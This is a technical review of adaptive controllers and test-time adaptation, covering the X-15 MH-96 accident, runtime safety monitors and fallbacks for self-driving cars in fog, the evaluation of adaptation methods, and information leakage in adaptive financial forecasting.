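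*Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2008) explains how the MH-96 flight controller worked. It compared the plane's measured rate of rotation with the desired rate and moved the control surfaces to reduce the difference, with a gain that set the strength of the correction. Too little gain made the plane sluggish and too much made it oscillate, and the best value changed with speed and altitude. The MH-96 kept raising the gain until oscillations near 0.5 Hz passed a threshold, then lowered it. This method needed no accurate model of the aerodynamics, but by design it kept the system close to instability. Pilots generally rated X-15-3, which used the MH-96, at least as highly as the two planes with fixed gains.

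On 15 November 1967, a minute after the X-15-3 launched, a motor in one of its experiments began to cause electrical interference. The plane drifted off its heading, peaked at 266,000 feet and went into a spin at Mach 5. The pilot, Michael Adams, came out of the spin in an inverted dive. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) reports that the MH-96, the plane's adaptive flight control system, then drove the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. The plane began to break up 17 seconds later, and Adams was killed. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes this as the only aerospace flight accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

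Barshi and colleagues conclude that the oscillations destroyed the plane, and that switching off the MH-96, its adaptive controller, would probably have prevented them. This safeguard depended on Adams remembering to switch the controller off when he changed to another control stick, as he was supposed to. The evidence suggests that he forgot. He had a very heavy workload and no reliable backup instruments at high altitude.

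Dydek and colleagues simulated the flight with a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The simulation reproduced the drift, the spin and the MH-96's oscillations, but not the recovery from the spin. They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller that had a stability proof, and the simulated plane completed its flight. They conclude that all 200 or so flights would have been safe with such a controller. One simulated fault cannot support that claim, especially since they had designed the new controller for this kind of fault. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010) returns to these "how and what if" scenarios.

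### Proofs that omitted part of the system

A stability proof applies only to systems that meet its assumptions. By 1980, researchers had proved that several adaptive controllers were stable, assuming that engineers knew the system's relative degree, which is roughly how many stages of lag separate a command from its effect. But real machines always have some fast dynamics, such as vibrations, that the model omits. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) showed in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that such dynamics could make these controllers unstable under ordinary conditions.

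In one simulation, the controller was designed for a first-order system, but the simulated system also had a fast, well-damped vibration. The command was constant, and a small sine wave disturbed the measured output. The output appeared to settle into a steady ripple, but one of the controller's parameters kept drifting until the system became unstable.

The drift came from the update rule, which changes each parameter in proportion to the error times a measured signal. If both contain the same oscillation, their product contains sin²(ωt), which averages one half, so the parameter keeps moving in one direction. Halving the disturbance halves both factors, so the drift is a quarter as fast and instability takes about four times as long. Rohrs and colleagues found that a disturbance of any size would cause instability if it lasted long enough. Collapse in test-time adaptation can build up in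 a similar way.

One way to limit an adapted model is to keep its parameters inside a fixed boundary. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, uses this to prove robustness to unmodelled dynamics, but only for linear systems that do not change over time and whose full state the controller can measure. The driving method P²-TTA has no fixed boundary because its limits move with the weights.

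### What a modern proof assumes

*Neural-Fly* shows how much a modern guarantee can cover when a system adapts only a few numbers. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, trained a network on 12 minutes of drone flight in six wind speeds. In flight the network stays fixed, and the controller estimates the force of the wind as

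f ≈ φ(position, velocity) · a,

where φ is the network's output and a is a short list of coefficients. Only a adapts. The drone works out the actual force from its acceleration, so it has a noisy label for its prediction 50 times a second. The controller updates a using both this prediction error and the drone's distance from its planned path.

Their theorem states that the position error shrinks exponentially until it is no larger than the greatest value of

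C₁‖d‖ + C₂‖ε‖ + C₃(λ‖a‖ + ‖ȧ‖).

d is the part of the wind force that no choice of coefficients can reproduce, ε is measurement noise, and ȧ is how fast the correct coefficients change. The constant λ pulls the coefficients towards zero, and the C's depend on the design. Gusty wind increases ȧ, and a kind of wind the network cannot represent increases d. The guarantee still holds in both cases, but it allows a larger error.

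The average position error was 2.9 cm in still air and 8.7 cm in wind of 12.1 m/s, about twice the strongest wind in training. A standard non-learning controller had an error of 21.6 cm in that wind. Engineers could not have predicted the 8.7 cm from the theorem, because they cannot know d for a wind they have not tested. The theorem also holds only if the motors can deliver the force the controller requests, and O'Connell and colleagues say that behaviour near the motors' limits needs more research.

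A camera-based driving model in fog meets few of these conditions. It usually has no labels, and it may change thousands of weights that affect its output in complicated ways. Engineers would also have no useful limit on d, because one missed pedestrian can be a very large error.

### Monitors for learned driving models

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that most published work on end-to-end driving improves test results but offers no formal guarantees, and that practical systems will probably need a monitor around the learned planner. Some monitors compare the planned path with physical safety limits or with predictions of where other road users will go, while *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) checks whether the path matches the manoeuvre the model described in words.

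*Argus* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) adds a monitor and a fallback to three end-to-end driving models. The monitor predicts the next three seconds of movement from simple vehicle physics and enlarges every road user's outline to allow for error. If it predicts a collision in about four of the last five frames, a rule-based controller takes over. The controller returns control to the model after 20 consecutive frames without a hazard.

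In a simulator, this cut collisions by 51% on average when the monitor used camera-based perception, and by 57% when it used exact positions from the simulator. Wang and colleagues' formal guarantee assumes accurate perception and dynamics, but the version built on UniAD still had 3.9 collisions per kilometre with exact positions. One reason may be that the fallback's guarantee covers only running into something ahead, so the car can still be hit from the side.

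The fallback's settings are also unsuitable for a real motorway. They include a braking rate of 20 m/s², about twice what tyres can achieve. At 25 m/s, the fallback aims for a gap of about 31 metres to a stationary object, half the distance a car needs to stop when braking at 5 m/s². Each camera-based check took about 365 milliseconds on the researchers' hardware, so four checks in sequence would take about 1.5 seconds, during which a car at 25 m/s would travel about 37 metres.

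A monitor also protects only against the dangers its safe set rules out. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, gave simulated cars faulty high-level commands, such as to skip a checkpoint or enter a restricted area. A Simplex layer designed to prevent collisions detected none of these faults, and trips succeeded 44% of the time with or without it. A monitor that also predicted whether the trip could still succeed raised the success rate to 73%. An adapted model could likewise leave its operational design domain (ODD) without triggering a collision monitor.

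### Stopping in the fog

In the recurring example, the car needs about 75 metres to detect the fog, for a shift of one standard deviation in its haze score. It then needs

25²/(2 × 5) = 62.5 metres

to stop. It comes to rest 137.5 metres into the fog, eight seconds after entering it, even if the brakes respond instantly.

The alarm therefore cannot ensure that the car stops in time for anything closer than that. If the camera misses a lorry stopped 100 metres into the fog, the alarm comes 25 metres before the lorry and the car hits it at 19 m/s. To avoid this, the car has to slow down before it reaches the fog or use a sensor that can still detect the lorry.

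A car that can reliably detect obstacles 50 metres ahead can drive at 20 m/s, because it travels 10 metres during a half-second delay and another 40 while braking to a stop at 5 m/s². Slowing from 25 to 20 m/s at the same braking rate takes 22.5 metres, which is less than it takes to stop.

A mild response also makes false alarms less harmful, so engineers can lower the threshold. Under the formula for detection delay, accepting one false alarm an hour instead of one per 100 hours cuts the delay from 30 frames to 21. The car could start slowing after 52 metres and brake harder only after the stronger alarm.

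### Independent sensing

A safety filter that uses the driving model's perception misses whatever that perception misses. If the model adapts, the filter's inputs change too, and the filter's pre-deployment tests no longer apply. The filter should at least have its own frozen perception network, but that network may still miss a pedestrian that the driving model misses in the same foggy image.

A different kind of sensor can help more. Radar works much better than a camera in fog, although it shows less detail. If a camera and a radar each miss 10% of obstacles and their misses are independent, together they miss 1%. If they tend to miss the same obstacles, the figure can be as high as 10%. Engineers therefore have to measure how often both sensors miss the same obstacle in real fog, which they can't learn from testing each sensor separately. Argus leaves this question open because its design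 excludes sensor faults.

### Choosing a response

Stopping is the usual last resort, but a stationary car can be dangerous to others. Suppose a driver behind it is travelling at 25 m/s, can see 50 metres ahead, takes one second to react and brakes at 8 m/s². That driver hits the stopped car at 15 m/s (54 km/h). If the car ahead had continued at 12 m/s, the driver would have slowed to its speed after closing only 24 metres of the gap, without a collision. Robotaxis that stopped in traffic have also blocked roads. Argus treats stalling as a hazard and tries to steer around whatever caused it.

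Aircraft can sometimes use a simpler fallback than cars, which have no single manoeuvre that is safe on nearly every road. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes Auto GCAS, a fighter-jet system that prevents crashes into the ground. Its backup controller performs a fixed roll and pull.

| Response | Effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Stops further updates | Keeps any damage already done |
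| Roll back | Restores the tested model | That model may be worse in fog |
| Slow down | Shortens the stopping distance and gives more time to react | Does not make the car see a missed obstacle; traffic behind may be faster |
| Leave the ODD | Ends automated driving by handing over to a person or taking the next exit | The car must stay safe until the handover or exit |
| Stop | Removes the car's own speed from the danger | Others may hit it, especially in a live lane |

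Freezing or rolling back the adapted model is most useful when an alarm shows that the model itself has got worse. Neither step slows the car, however. Lim and colleagues found that a full reset can lower accuracy at first, so a car should slow down before or during a rollback in fog.

If the alarm shows only that fog has arrived, slowing down is usually the better first response, because the adaptation may be helping. The system can pause updates until it has evidence that they are safe. If the ODD excludes the fog, the car also has to end automated driving, and if nobody can take over, it should look for a place to stop outside the traffic lane. Its perception has to work in fog for it to get there, so engineers have to test this part of the fallback in fog too.

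## Testing whether adaptation helps

A useful test of adaptation compares the same car with adaptation on and off. Many published tests are poor guides to how that comparison would turn out because they average over shuffled images, give the model unlimited time and use the correct answers to choose its settings. A more realistic test removes these advantages one at a time and ends with the model controlling a car.

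### Comparing with the frozen model

The frozen and adapted models should process the same recordings in the same order, so that any difference in their scores comes from adaptation. A useful second baseline only recomputes the normalisation statistics, the form of adaptation that needs the least computation. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, EATA beat the frozen model by an average of 12.25 percentage points, but nearly all of that gain came from recomputing the statistics, because EATA's training steps had almost no effect.

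An update that barely changes the model will pass most tests for harm, so engineers should also record how many images contribute to updates and how much the weights change.

### Reporting each condition separately

The same study covers 15 kinds of image damage at five levels of severity, or 75 conditions, with 10,000 images in each. Tent's gain averaged 13.29 points, ranging from 4.0 points at the mildest level to 24.9 at the most severe. In the hardest condition, severe impulse noise, Tent raised accuracy from 27.1% to 67.0%.

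Tent did worse than the frozen model at the three mildest levels of changed brightness and at the mildest levels of fog, contrast and defocus blur. The other two methods did worse in the same six conditions and at the second level of fog. The frozen model was already at least 90% accurate in all seven of these conditions. On the mildest brightness change, Tent lost 1.14 points and recomputed statistics lost 0.79.

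These losses are small, but mild conditions are common on the road, and the benchmark gives all 75 conditions equal weight. Suppose a car spends 95% of its time in conditions where Tent loses 1.14 points and 5% in conditions where it gains 24.9. The average gain is 0.16 points. Engineers should report each condition separately and weight any average by how often the car will encounter it. They should include clear weather, because a car that adapts continuously will do most of its adapting in it.

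### Counting the cases that get worse

Even within one condition, an average can hide harm. Adaptation worsened the results for 58.7% of the heart scans described earlier, for example. Wang and colleagues measure such harm with the harmful accepted area. They find the connected regions where the adapted model's labels differ from the frozen model's, then check each region against the correct labels. The harmful accepted area is the share of the changed area that lies in regions where the error increased.

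Suppose adaptation relabels three regions of a street image, with 500, 300 and 200 pixels. If only the 300-pixel region gets worse, the harmful accepted area is 300 of the 1,000 relabeled pixels, or 0.3. A model that changes nothing scores zero, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy, but it can reveal errors that an accuracy score misses. In one slice of a heart scan, adaptation raised the overlap score from 0.55 to 0.56, but the harmful accepted area was 0.90. The adapted model had enlarged a heart chamber that was not in that slice, and the overlap score did not count this mistake.

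Wang and colleagues also adapted a model trained on ordinary street scenes to images taken in bad weather and at night. For each image, they ran eight Tent steps and then reset the model. The accuracy score ranges from 0 to 1 and measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes such as road and pedestrian.

| Condition | Frozen model | Adapted model | Images made worse | Harmful accepted area |
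|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.474 | 0.486 | 48.0% | 0.445 |
| Rain | 0.364 | 0.387 | 31.0% | 0.448 |
| Snow | 0.349 | 0.367 | 39.0% | 0.455 |
| Night | 0.194 | 0.182 | 57.5% | 0.501 |

In fog, adaptation raised average accuracy but lowered accuracy on nearly half the images. The average gain was 0.054 on the images that improved, and the average loss was 0.034 on the others. In rain, going from one adaptation step to eight raised accuracy from 0.378 to 0.387 but increased the harmful accepted area from 0.264 to 0.448. Accuracy peaked at seven steps, so an engineer who looked only at accuracy would probably choose seven, although a single step would be the choice for limiting harmful changes.

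Calculating the harmful accepted area requires correct labels, so Wang and colleagues tried a warning signal that needs none, the number of separate regions that adaptation had changed. With a low learning rate and four steps per image, this number had a correlation of 0.50 with the harmful accepted area on the driving images. With a learning rate 20 times higher and eight steps, the correlation was −0.15, so more changed regions went with slightly less harm. The correlation was negative from the first step, which suggests that the size of the steps caused the change, rather than their number. A warning signal therefore needs to be tested at the exact settings the car will use.

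A second signal, the share of pixels that changed, kept a weak positive correlation of 0.14 at the higher learning rate. Wang and colleagues used it to decide which images should go back to the frozen model's output. Overall, it worked no better than choosing the same number of images at random, although it helped in fog. This random comparison is useful for testing any rule that decides when to adapt, because going back to the frozen model more often reduces harmful changes whichever images the rule picks.

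The rule also needs testing on data that played no part in its design. Wang and colleagues' rule cut the harmful accepted area by 90% on the heart scans, but test results from those scans had influenced the design. On a new set of prostate scans, it cut that area by 39%, and its choice of scans was again no better than random.

### Enforcing real deadlines

Most benchmarks supply the next images only after the model has finished updating, but a car's cameras keep producing images during the update. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) tested nine adaptation methods on 15 kinds of image damage under 16 kinds of time limit, for 240 timed evaluations per method. Without a time limit, CMF was the most accurate method on ten of the 15 kinds of damage. With limits, it did worse than another method in 211 of the 240 evaluations and worse than the frozen model in 79.

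In the strictest test, a new batch arrived about every 40 milliseconds, just enough time for the frozen model to process it. Batches that arrived while a method was still busy could be lost. If a method processes a share α of the batches with accuracy a, and lost batches count as wrong, its overall accuracy is

α × a.

A method that processes a fraction α of the batches with accuracy a beats a frozen model that processes all of them with accuracy a₀ only if a > a₀/α. A method that processes half the batches must therefore be twice as accurate as the frozen model to break even, which is impossible if the frozen model is right more than half the time.

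| Method | Batches processed | Accuracy on those batches | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 100% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| Recomputed statistics | 97.2% | 31.7% | 30.8% |
| EATA without its weight penalty | 41.0% | 45.6% | 18.7% |
| Tent | 41.2% | 40.3% | 16.6% |
| CMF | 25.1% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| SAR | 20.6% | 37.6% | 7.8% |

A car's camera supplies a frame every 100 milliseconds. If processing and updating take 160 milliseconds per frame, the car can use only 62.5% of its frames. If skipped frames count as errors, adaptation would need an impossible 128% accuracy on the remaining frames to match a frozen model that is 80% accurate on every frame. This scoring is harsh on a system that tracks objects over time, because it can often estimate a pedestrian's position through one lost frame. But a pedestrian may step out during that frame, and the car travels another 2.5 metres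 before the next one.

Tent took 41 milliseconds to deliver its predictions, almost as fast as the frozen model, and then another 56 milliseconds to update. If a second processor handles the update, the test should include the delay before the new weights reach the driving model. Sreeram and colleagues measured these times on a desktop graphics card, and the best methods differed on other hardware, so engineers need to repeat the measurements on the car's own computer.

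Another of their tests stopped all updates once a method had used one second of extra computing time. Five of the six methods that train weights then fell to 0.1% accuracy, equivalent to random guessing among 1,000 classes, because they had replaced the training statistics in their normalisation layers with averages from too few batches. The sixth method kept the training statistics and held its accuracy at 32.2%. Freezing an adapted model is one possible response to an alarm, so engineers should stop the updates at many different moments during a test and check that the model still works each time.

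### Running long and correlated streams

Short tests can miss the collapse described earlier, and tests on shuffled images don't show the effect of seeing the same road for minutes at a time. In *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024) chose Tent's settings on one benchmark and used them on another, CIFAR-100-C, where accuracy rose from 53.6% to 59.6%. When they repeated the stream ten times, settings chosen the same way gave 28.7%, while the best available settings gave 60.4%.

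A driving test should therefore play recordings in their original order and run for at least the longest period between resets. If the system resets only when the car is parked, that could be eight hours, or 288,000 frames. The recordings should go from clear weather into fog and back again, and include some long stretches of nearly identical road. When engineers calculate uncertainty, they should treat each drive as one observation, because its frames are correlated.

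The stream should also contain bad data, since a model that learns from its inputs can learn from faulty or malicious ones. A dirty lens or an attacker feeding the system misleading images could push every update in the same direction. If a method uses statistics from a whole batch, a few bad images can also change its predictions for the good ones. Engineers can screen inputs before the model learns from them, limit how much any one input can change the model, and keep a frozen copy for comparison and recovery. Screening may miss bad inputs that look normal, so the test should measure how much damage different amounts of bad data do with every defence switched on.

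### Choosing settings without test labels

Engineers have to choose a learning rate and other settings before running any of these tests. Many published results use settings chosen with access to the correct answers for the test data. Cygert and colleagues compared several ways of choosing settings without those answers, across seven adaptation methods and five image datasets. The table shows the accuracy on ImageNet-C with the settings each approach selected.

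| Basis for choosing the settings | Tent | EATA |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| Lowest entropy on the test images | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Accuracy on the original kind of data | 28.0% | 28.9% |
| Accuracy on another benchmark | 31.1% | 14.6% |
| Accuracy on 100 labelled test images | 30.3% | 32.3% |
| Accuracy on all test images (unavailable in use) | 31.4% | 36.0% |

Choosing settings by entropy fails because it favours the ones that make these methods collapse. More generally, the quantity a method optimises is a poor measure of its success.

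Choosing settings with 100 labels worked well in most of the experiments, usually coming within one percentage point of the best settings. With 100 labels, an accuracy near 30% has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so they can't reliably separate two good settings but can still be used to reject one whose accuracy has collapsed. A manufacturer could label 100 foggy images from many different drives before deployment.

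Keeping the frozen model should always be one of the options. On DomainNet-126, which includes photographs and sketches, the frozen model scored 54.7%. Tent reached only 52.2% and EATA 54.4%, even with the best settings found using all the labels.

The best setting can also differ between samples of the same kind of data. Wang and colleagues chose two update steps because that number gave the lowest harmful accepted area on 20 heart scans, but three steps would have been better on the 230 test scans. After choosing a setting, engineers need fresh recordings for the final test, because the best score among many settings is usually partly due to luck.

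### Finishing in closed loop

Testing on recorded drives is a good way to reject bad methods with little effort, especially if the recordings are varied. In *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark that recreates real traffic scenes in a simulator, the model with the largest path error on recordings also drove worst when it controlled the car. The study still concludes that closed-loop tests, in which the model controls the car, are essential. For a model that adapts, only these tests include the effect of its driving on its updates.

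In the closed-loop test, the frozen and adapted models should drive the same routes, with the same weather and starting positions for other road users. The complete system should be running, including the monitor, resets and fallback. The routes should include fog that appears while the car is travelling at full speed. Engineers should also run both models in simulated clear weather, because simulated images differ from real ones and part of any improvement may come from adapting to the simulator instead of the fog.

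Closed-loop tests also need more than one score. In those by Fang and colleagues, the model whose collision rate fell most still completed only 20% of its routes successfully. The tests also used only ten routes, far too few for a reliable comparison. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a real drop in collisions from 40% to 30% requires about 350 routes per model if the two models drive different routes. Using the same routes for both can reduce that number.

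### What a test without failures proves

Suppose an adapted car enters simulated fog 300 times and never crashes. If its true crash rate per entry is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, or approximately e^(−300p). A rate of 1% would give a clean record only about 5% of the time, so the engineers can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. In general, no failures in n independent trials give a 95% upper limit of about

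3/n,

because e⁻³ is about 5%. Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that nobody in a trial has had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30 and advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. The same question applies to a test car that records collisions but not near misses. For very small samples the exact formula is better, and it shows that ten clean routes rule out only crash rates above 26%.

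For road deaths, the rule leads to enormous distances. In the calculation by Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, human drivers have 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that an automated car is no worse, the failure-free distance must be

3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles,

or about 440 million kilometres. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. If 1% of that driving is in fog, showing the same rate for fog alone would take about 1,250 years. A single failure raises the required distance by more than half. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence of safety.

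The rule also assumes independent trials. A thousand miles in the same fog bank are much weaker evidence than a thousand miles spread over many fog banks. An adapting model makes the trials even less independent because an error in its weights can persist from one mile to the next.

Manufacturers therefore have to combine road tests with other evidence, such as proofs about the fallback. They can also deploy the system in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes how a manufacturer can limit the risk while there is little evidence and rely more on the system as its record of safe operation grows.

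### What must stay fixed

Past mileage is evidence about future driving only if the failure rate stays about the same. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) notes that the failure rate changes when a car's learned components change with experience and when the car moves to a different environment. Both happen when a car adapts as it drives into fog.

A change of environment makes old evidence much less valuable, even when the car stays the same. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much a car's winter record adds to confidence in its summer safety. The calculation assumes 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and 80% confidence beforehand that each season's failure rate is below one in 10,000 driving scenarios. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, confidence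 that the summer rate is below one in 1,000 is at least 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this minimum to 89.9%, about the same as another 120 failure-free summer scenarios would.

This method works when the new conditions are probably no worse than the old ones. A car going from clear weather into fog faces worse conditions, so its clear-weather record would count for less. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also leave changes to the car's software to future work, so their figures do not cover a model that updates itself.

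Engineers can still collect useful evidence if they test the whole adaptive system instead of one set of weights. They must keep the starting weights, the update rule and its settings, the monitor and the fallback fixed. The car's current weights then depend only on the data it has received since it started from the tested model. If engineers later change the learning rate, the system is different and much of the old evidence may no longer apply, as with the warning signal that failed at a higher learning rate.

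The reset policy determines what counts as a trial. If the car returns to its original weights every ten minutes, each ten-minute period starts from a known model, and a thousand hours of driving contain 6,000 trials. With no failures, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 0.05% per period, or one failure in 333 hours, provided that the periods are independent. This is far from proof of safety, but it is evidence about a clearly defined system. Without resets, a car in its third year has weights that depend on all its earlier driving, and a week-long test provides little evidence about them.

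Limiting how far adaptation can change the model matters for the same reason. If the weights must stay within a fixed distance of the original ones, engineers know in advance which models the car could end up with. They cannot test them all, but they can search for the ones that perform worst.

To investigate a failure, engineers need to know which weights the model was using at the time. P²-TTA changes 30,208 weights in UniAD, which take up about 120 kilobytes at standard precision. Saving a copy every second would take about 435 megabytes an hour, which is manageable for a test car. With these copies and the recorded sensor data, engineers could rerun the model as it was within a second of the failure and check whether the frozen model would have made the same mistake.

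## Adapting financial forecasts and trading models

A trading firm eventually learns the actual outcome of every forecast, within a day for a forecast of tomorrow's return. It can then measure the adapted model's error directly and compare it with the frozen model's error on the same prices, which a car driving in fog cannot do. But the firm must wait longer for the outcomes of longer-range forecasts, the patterns in the data are weak, and other traders respond to the same patterns.

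### Weak signals and limited losses

*DoubleAdapt* (Zhao, Kong and Shen, 2023) compared ways of updating models that forecast next-day returns for several hundred Chinese stocks. The forecasts had an average correlation of 0.04 to 0.07 with the actual returns, where 1 would be perfect. Even the best forecasts explained less than 0.5% of the variation in returns between stocks. Their daily correlation with actual returns had a standard deviation of about 0.125, so it was probably negative on roughly three days in ten.

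Such a forecast can still make money over hundreds of stocks and thousands of days, but a month of results gives very little evidence of whether an update helped.

A firm can cap its losses from an adapted model in advance. If it lets the model invest 10% of its capital, without borrowing or short selling, it can lose at most that 10%. A stop-loss order, which closes a position once the price reaches a set level, is a weaker cap because the next available price may be much worse. When the Swiss National Bank stopped holding down the franc in January 2015, the currency jumped by more than 20% against the euro within minutes, and some traders lost more than they had deposited.

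### How much history to use

The oldest way to adapt a forecast is rolling re-estimation, which refits the model at regular intervals to a window of recent data. The estimates become noisier as the window shortens and more outdated as it lengthens.

Suppose a firm estimates the typical size of daily returns (their volatility) and sets a loss limit that it expects to exceed on 1% of days. Volatility is 1% a day and then doubles to 2%. If returns follow a bell curve with an average of zero, three windows give these results:

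| Window | Typical error of the estimate in calm conditions | Days over the limit in calm conditions | Estimate 20 days after the doubling | Chance of exceeding the limit that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 16% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 60 days | 9% | 1.2% | 1.4% | about 5% |
| 250 days | 4.5% | 1.0% | 1.1% | about 10% |

Here the short window is only slightly less accurate in calm conditions and much more accurate after the change. But a short window estimates average returns poorly. If a strategy earns an average of 0.05% a day and its daily returns have a standard deviation of 1%, the 20-day average has a standard error of 0.22 percentage points, more than four times the average daily return.

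For a quantity that drifts at random by about q a day, observed with noise σ, the squared error of an n-day average is roughly

σ²/n + q²n/3.

The first term is noise and the second is staleness. Their sum is smallest at n = √3 · σ/q. With σ = 1% and q = 0.002%, the best window is 866 trading days, or about three and a half years. Even then, the typical error is 0.048 percentage points, almost as large as the return the firm is trying to estimate. A trading model can therefore adapt its risk estimate within weeks but may need years to update its return estimate sensibly.

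### Learning how to update

Zhao and colleagues compared rolling retraining on all available data with incremental learning, which starts from the current model and trains it only on the latest data. Incremental learning is much faster, but it can fit the model to last month's market just as the market changes.

DoubleAdapt tries to learn from past shifts which updates will still be useful in the next period. Each round has four steps:

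1. One set of learned transformations changes the latest inputs and returns to look more like those of the coming period.
2. The forecaster starts from learned initial weights and takes one gradient step on the transformed data.
3. It forecasts the next period, and the system reverses the transformation of returns.
4. When the real returns arrive, the system uses the forecast error to improve both the transformations and the initial weights.

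This is meta-learning, or learning how to learn. The results below are for one type of network with memory, tested on the 300 largest stocks and on the next 500. Returns are annual and measured relative to the market.

| Method | Correlation, largest 300 | Excess return | Correlation, next 500 | Excess return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling retraining | 0.063 | 9.3% | 0.067 | 12.0% |
| Incremental learning | 0.063 | 11.7% | 0.064 | 16.3% |
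| DoubleAdapt | 0.069 | 13.0% | 0.069 | 17.5% |

The differences are small compared with the noise. The test ran from January 2017 to July 2020, or about 870 trading days, so each average correlation for the largest stocks has a standard error of about 0.004. DoubleAdapt's advantage over incremental learning on those stocks is 0.005. Comparing the methods on the same days removes some of that noise. Zhao and colleagues also averaged ten training runs, but all ten were tested on the same three and a half years of market history.

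If the annual gap between the two strategies' returns had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, a firm would need about 59 years of trading for the 1.3-point difference to reach two standard errors. The comparison also includes no frozen model, so it ranks ways of updating without measuring how much updating itself contributed.

### Correcting a frozen forecaster

More recent methods often leave the forecaster frozen and train a small adapter around it. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Principled Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting*, describe a common design:

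forecast = C_out(F(C_in(recent history))).

F is the frozen forecaster, and C_in and C_out are small modules that correct its input and output. When outcomes arrive, the system updates only these modules, using gradient steps on the squared error. The paper's own adapter, FAC, splits each series into slow and fast cycles, rescales and shifts each cycle, and adds the result to the original series. For exchange rates, FAC has between 3,152 and 6,992 adjustable parameters. Removing it restores the original forecaster.

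Unlike Tent, this adapter learns from real labels, but the full set of labels for a 96-day forecast is available only after 96 days. *Proactive Model Adaptation Against Concept Drift for Online Time Series Forecasting* (2024) finds that this delay can make a model adapt to conditions that have already passed. Its method estimates how far conditions have moved since the latest labelled examples and adjusts the model for the difference. Current inputs arrive without this delay, so they can reveal a shift early. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tests a method that uses them this way, but reports that accuracy still fell as the label delay grew from one step to twice the forecast horizon.

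*Correction-space Cross-variate Interaction for Test-time Adaptation in Time Series Forecasting* (Deng, Pechenizkiy and Deng, 2026) measures how often adapters make forecasts worse. It compares two existing methods, TAFAS and COSA, with its own method, CoRE, which extends COSA with a correction shared between related series. Across seven forecasters, six datasets and four horizons, CoRE reduced squared error by an average of 25.8% relative to the frozen model. For three of the forecasters, the paper also compares the adapted and frozen models' results on each batch.

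| Method | Batches made worse | Average change in squared error | Size of harm | Combinations of forecaster and dataset made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAFAS | 44.6% | −0.010 | 0.0138 | 8 of 18 |
| COSA | 27.7% | −0.087 | 0.0127 | 5 of 18 |
| CoRE | 23.2% | −0.117 | 0.0108 | 2 of 18 |

Even the best method did worse than the frozen model on nearly a quarter of batches. The last two columns are less reliable because Deng and colleagues describe the size of harm in two different ways. Their summary also counts two combinations that got worse on average with CoRE, but their detailed results show none.

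Exchange rates are the only financial data in this test, and the results for them look too good. When a simple linear forecaster was kept frozen, its squared error was nine times as large for 720-day forecasts as for 96-day ones, about the increase that random movements in exchange rates would produce. With CoRE, the 720-day error was only 1.8 times the 96-day error. If that were real, CoRE could forecast exchange rates almost three years ahead nearly as well as four months ahead.

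### Outcomes from the future

A more likely explanation is information leakage, in which a model learns from outcomes that nobody could have known when it made its forecast. Lau, Shao and Yeung (2025), in *Fast and Slow Streams for Online Time Series Forecasting Without Information Leakage*, show how this happened in earlier work on online forecasting, which updates the forecaster itself. In their example, each forecast covers four days:

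1. The model forecasts days 8 to 11.
2. On day 11 it receives the actual values for those days and updates its weights.
3. Its next forecast covers days 9 to 12, and the evaluation scores all four.

The model has already trained on three of the four values it is asked to forecast. With 48-day forecasts, it would have trained on 47 of 48. Lau and colleagues also point out that only day 12 is really a forecast, because the values for days 9 to 11 are already known.

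*Act Now* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had identified the same problem, and *The Forecast After the Forecast* (2026) applies the criticism to several well-known methods, including TAFAS.

COSA has a more serious problem. According to *DBCM* (2026), it predicts a batch and then updates on all the batch's outcomes, including those that have not yet happened at the time of the update. Wang and colleagues make a related objection. With batches of 25 forecasts, each 720 days long, the next forecast shares 719 of its 720 days with outcomes the adapter was just trained on.

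CoRE uses COSA as its base. Deng and colleagues state that their updates wait until outcomes are available, but the exchange-rate results are hard to reconcile with this. Wang and colleagues used only completed outcomes, and their frozen linear forecaster (OLS) had exactly the same errors as in the CoRE study, so the two studies probably used the same test set.

| Exchange-rate forecast | Frozen model | FAC, completed outcomes only | CoRE |
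|---|---|---|---|
| 192 days | 0.1727 | 0.1648 | 0.0812 |
| 336 days | 0.3225 | 0.2924 | 0.0947 |

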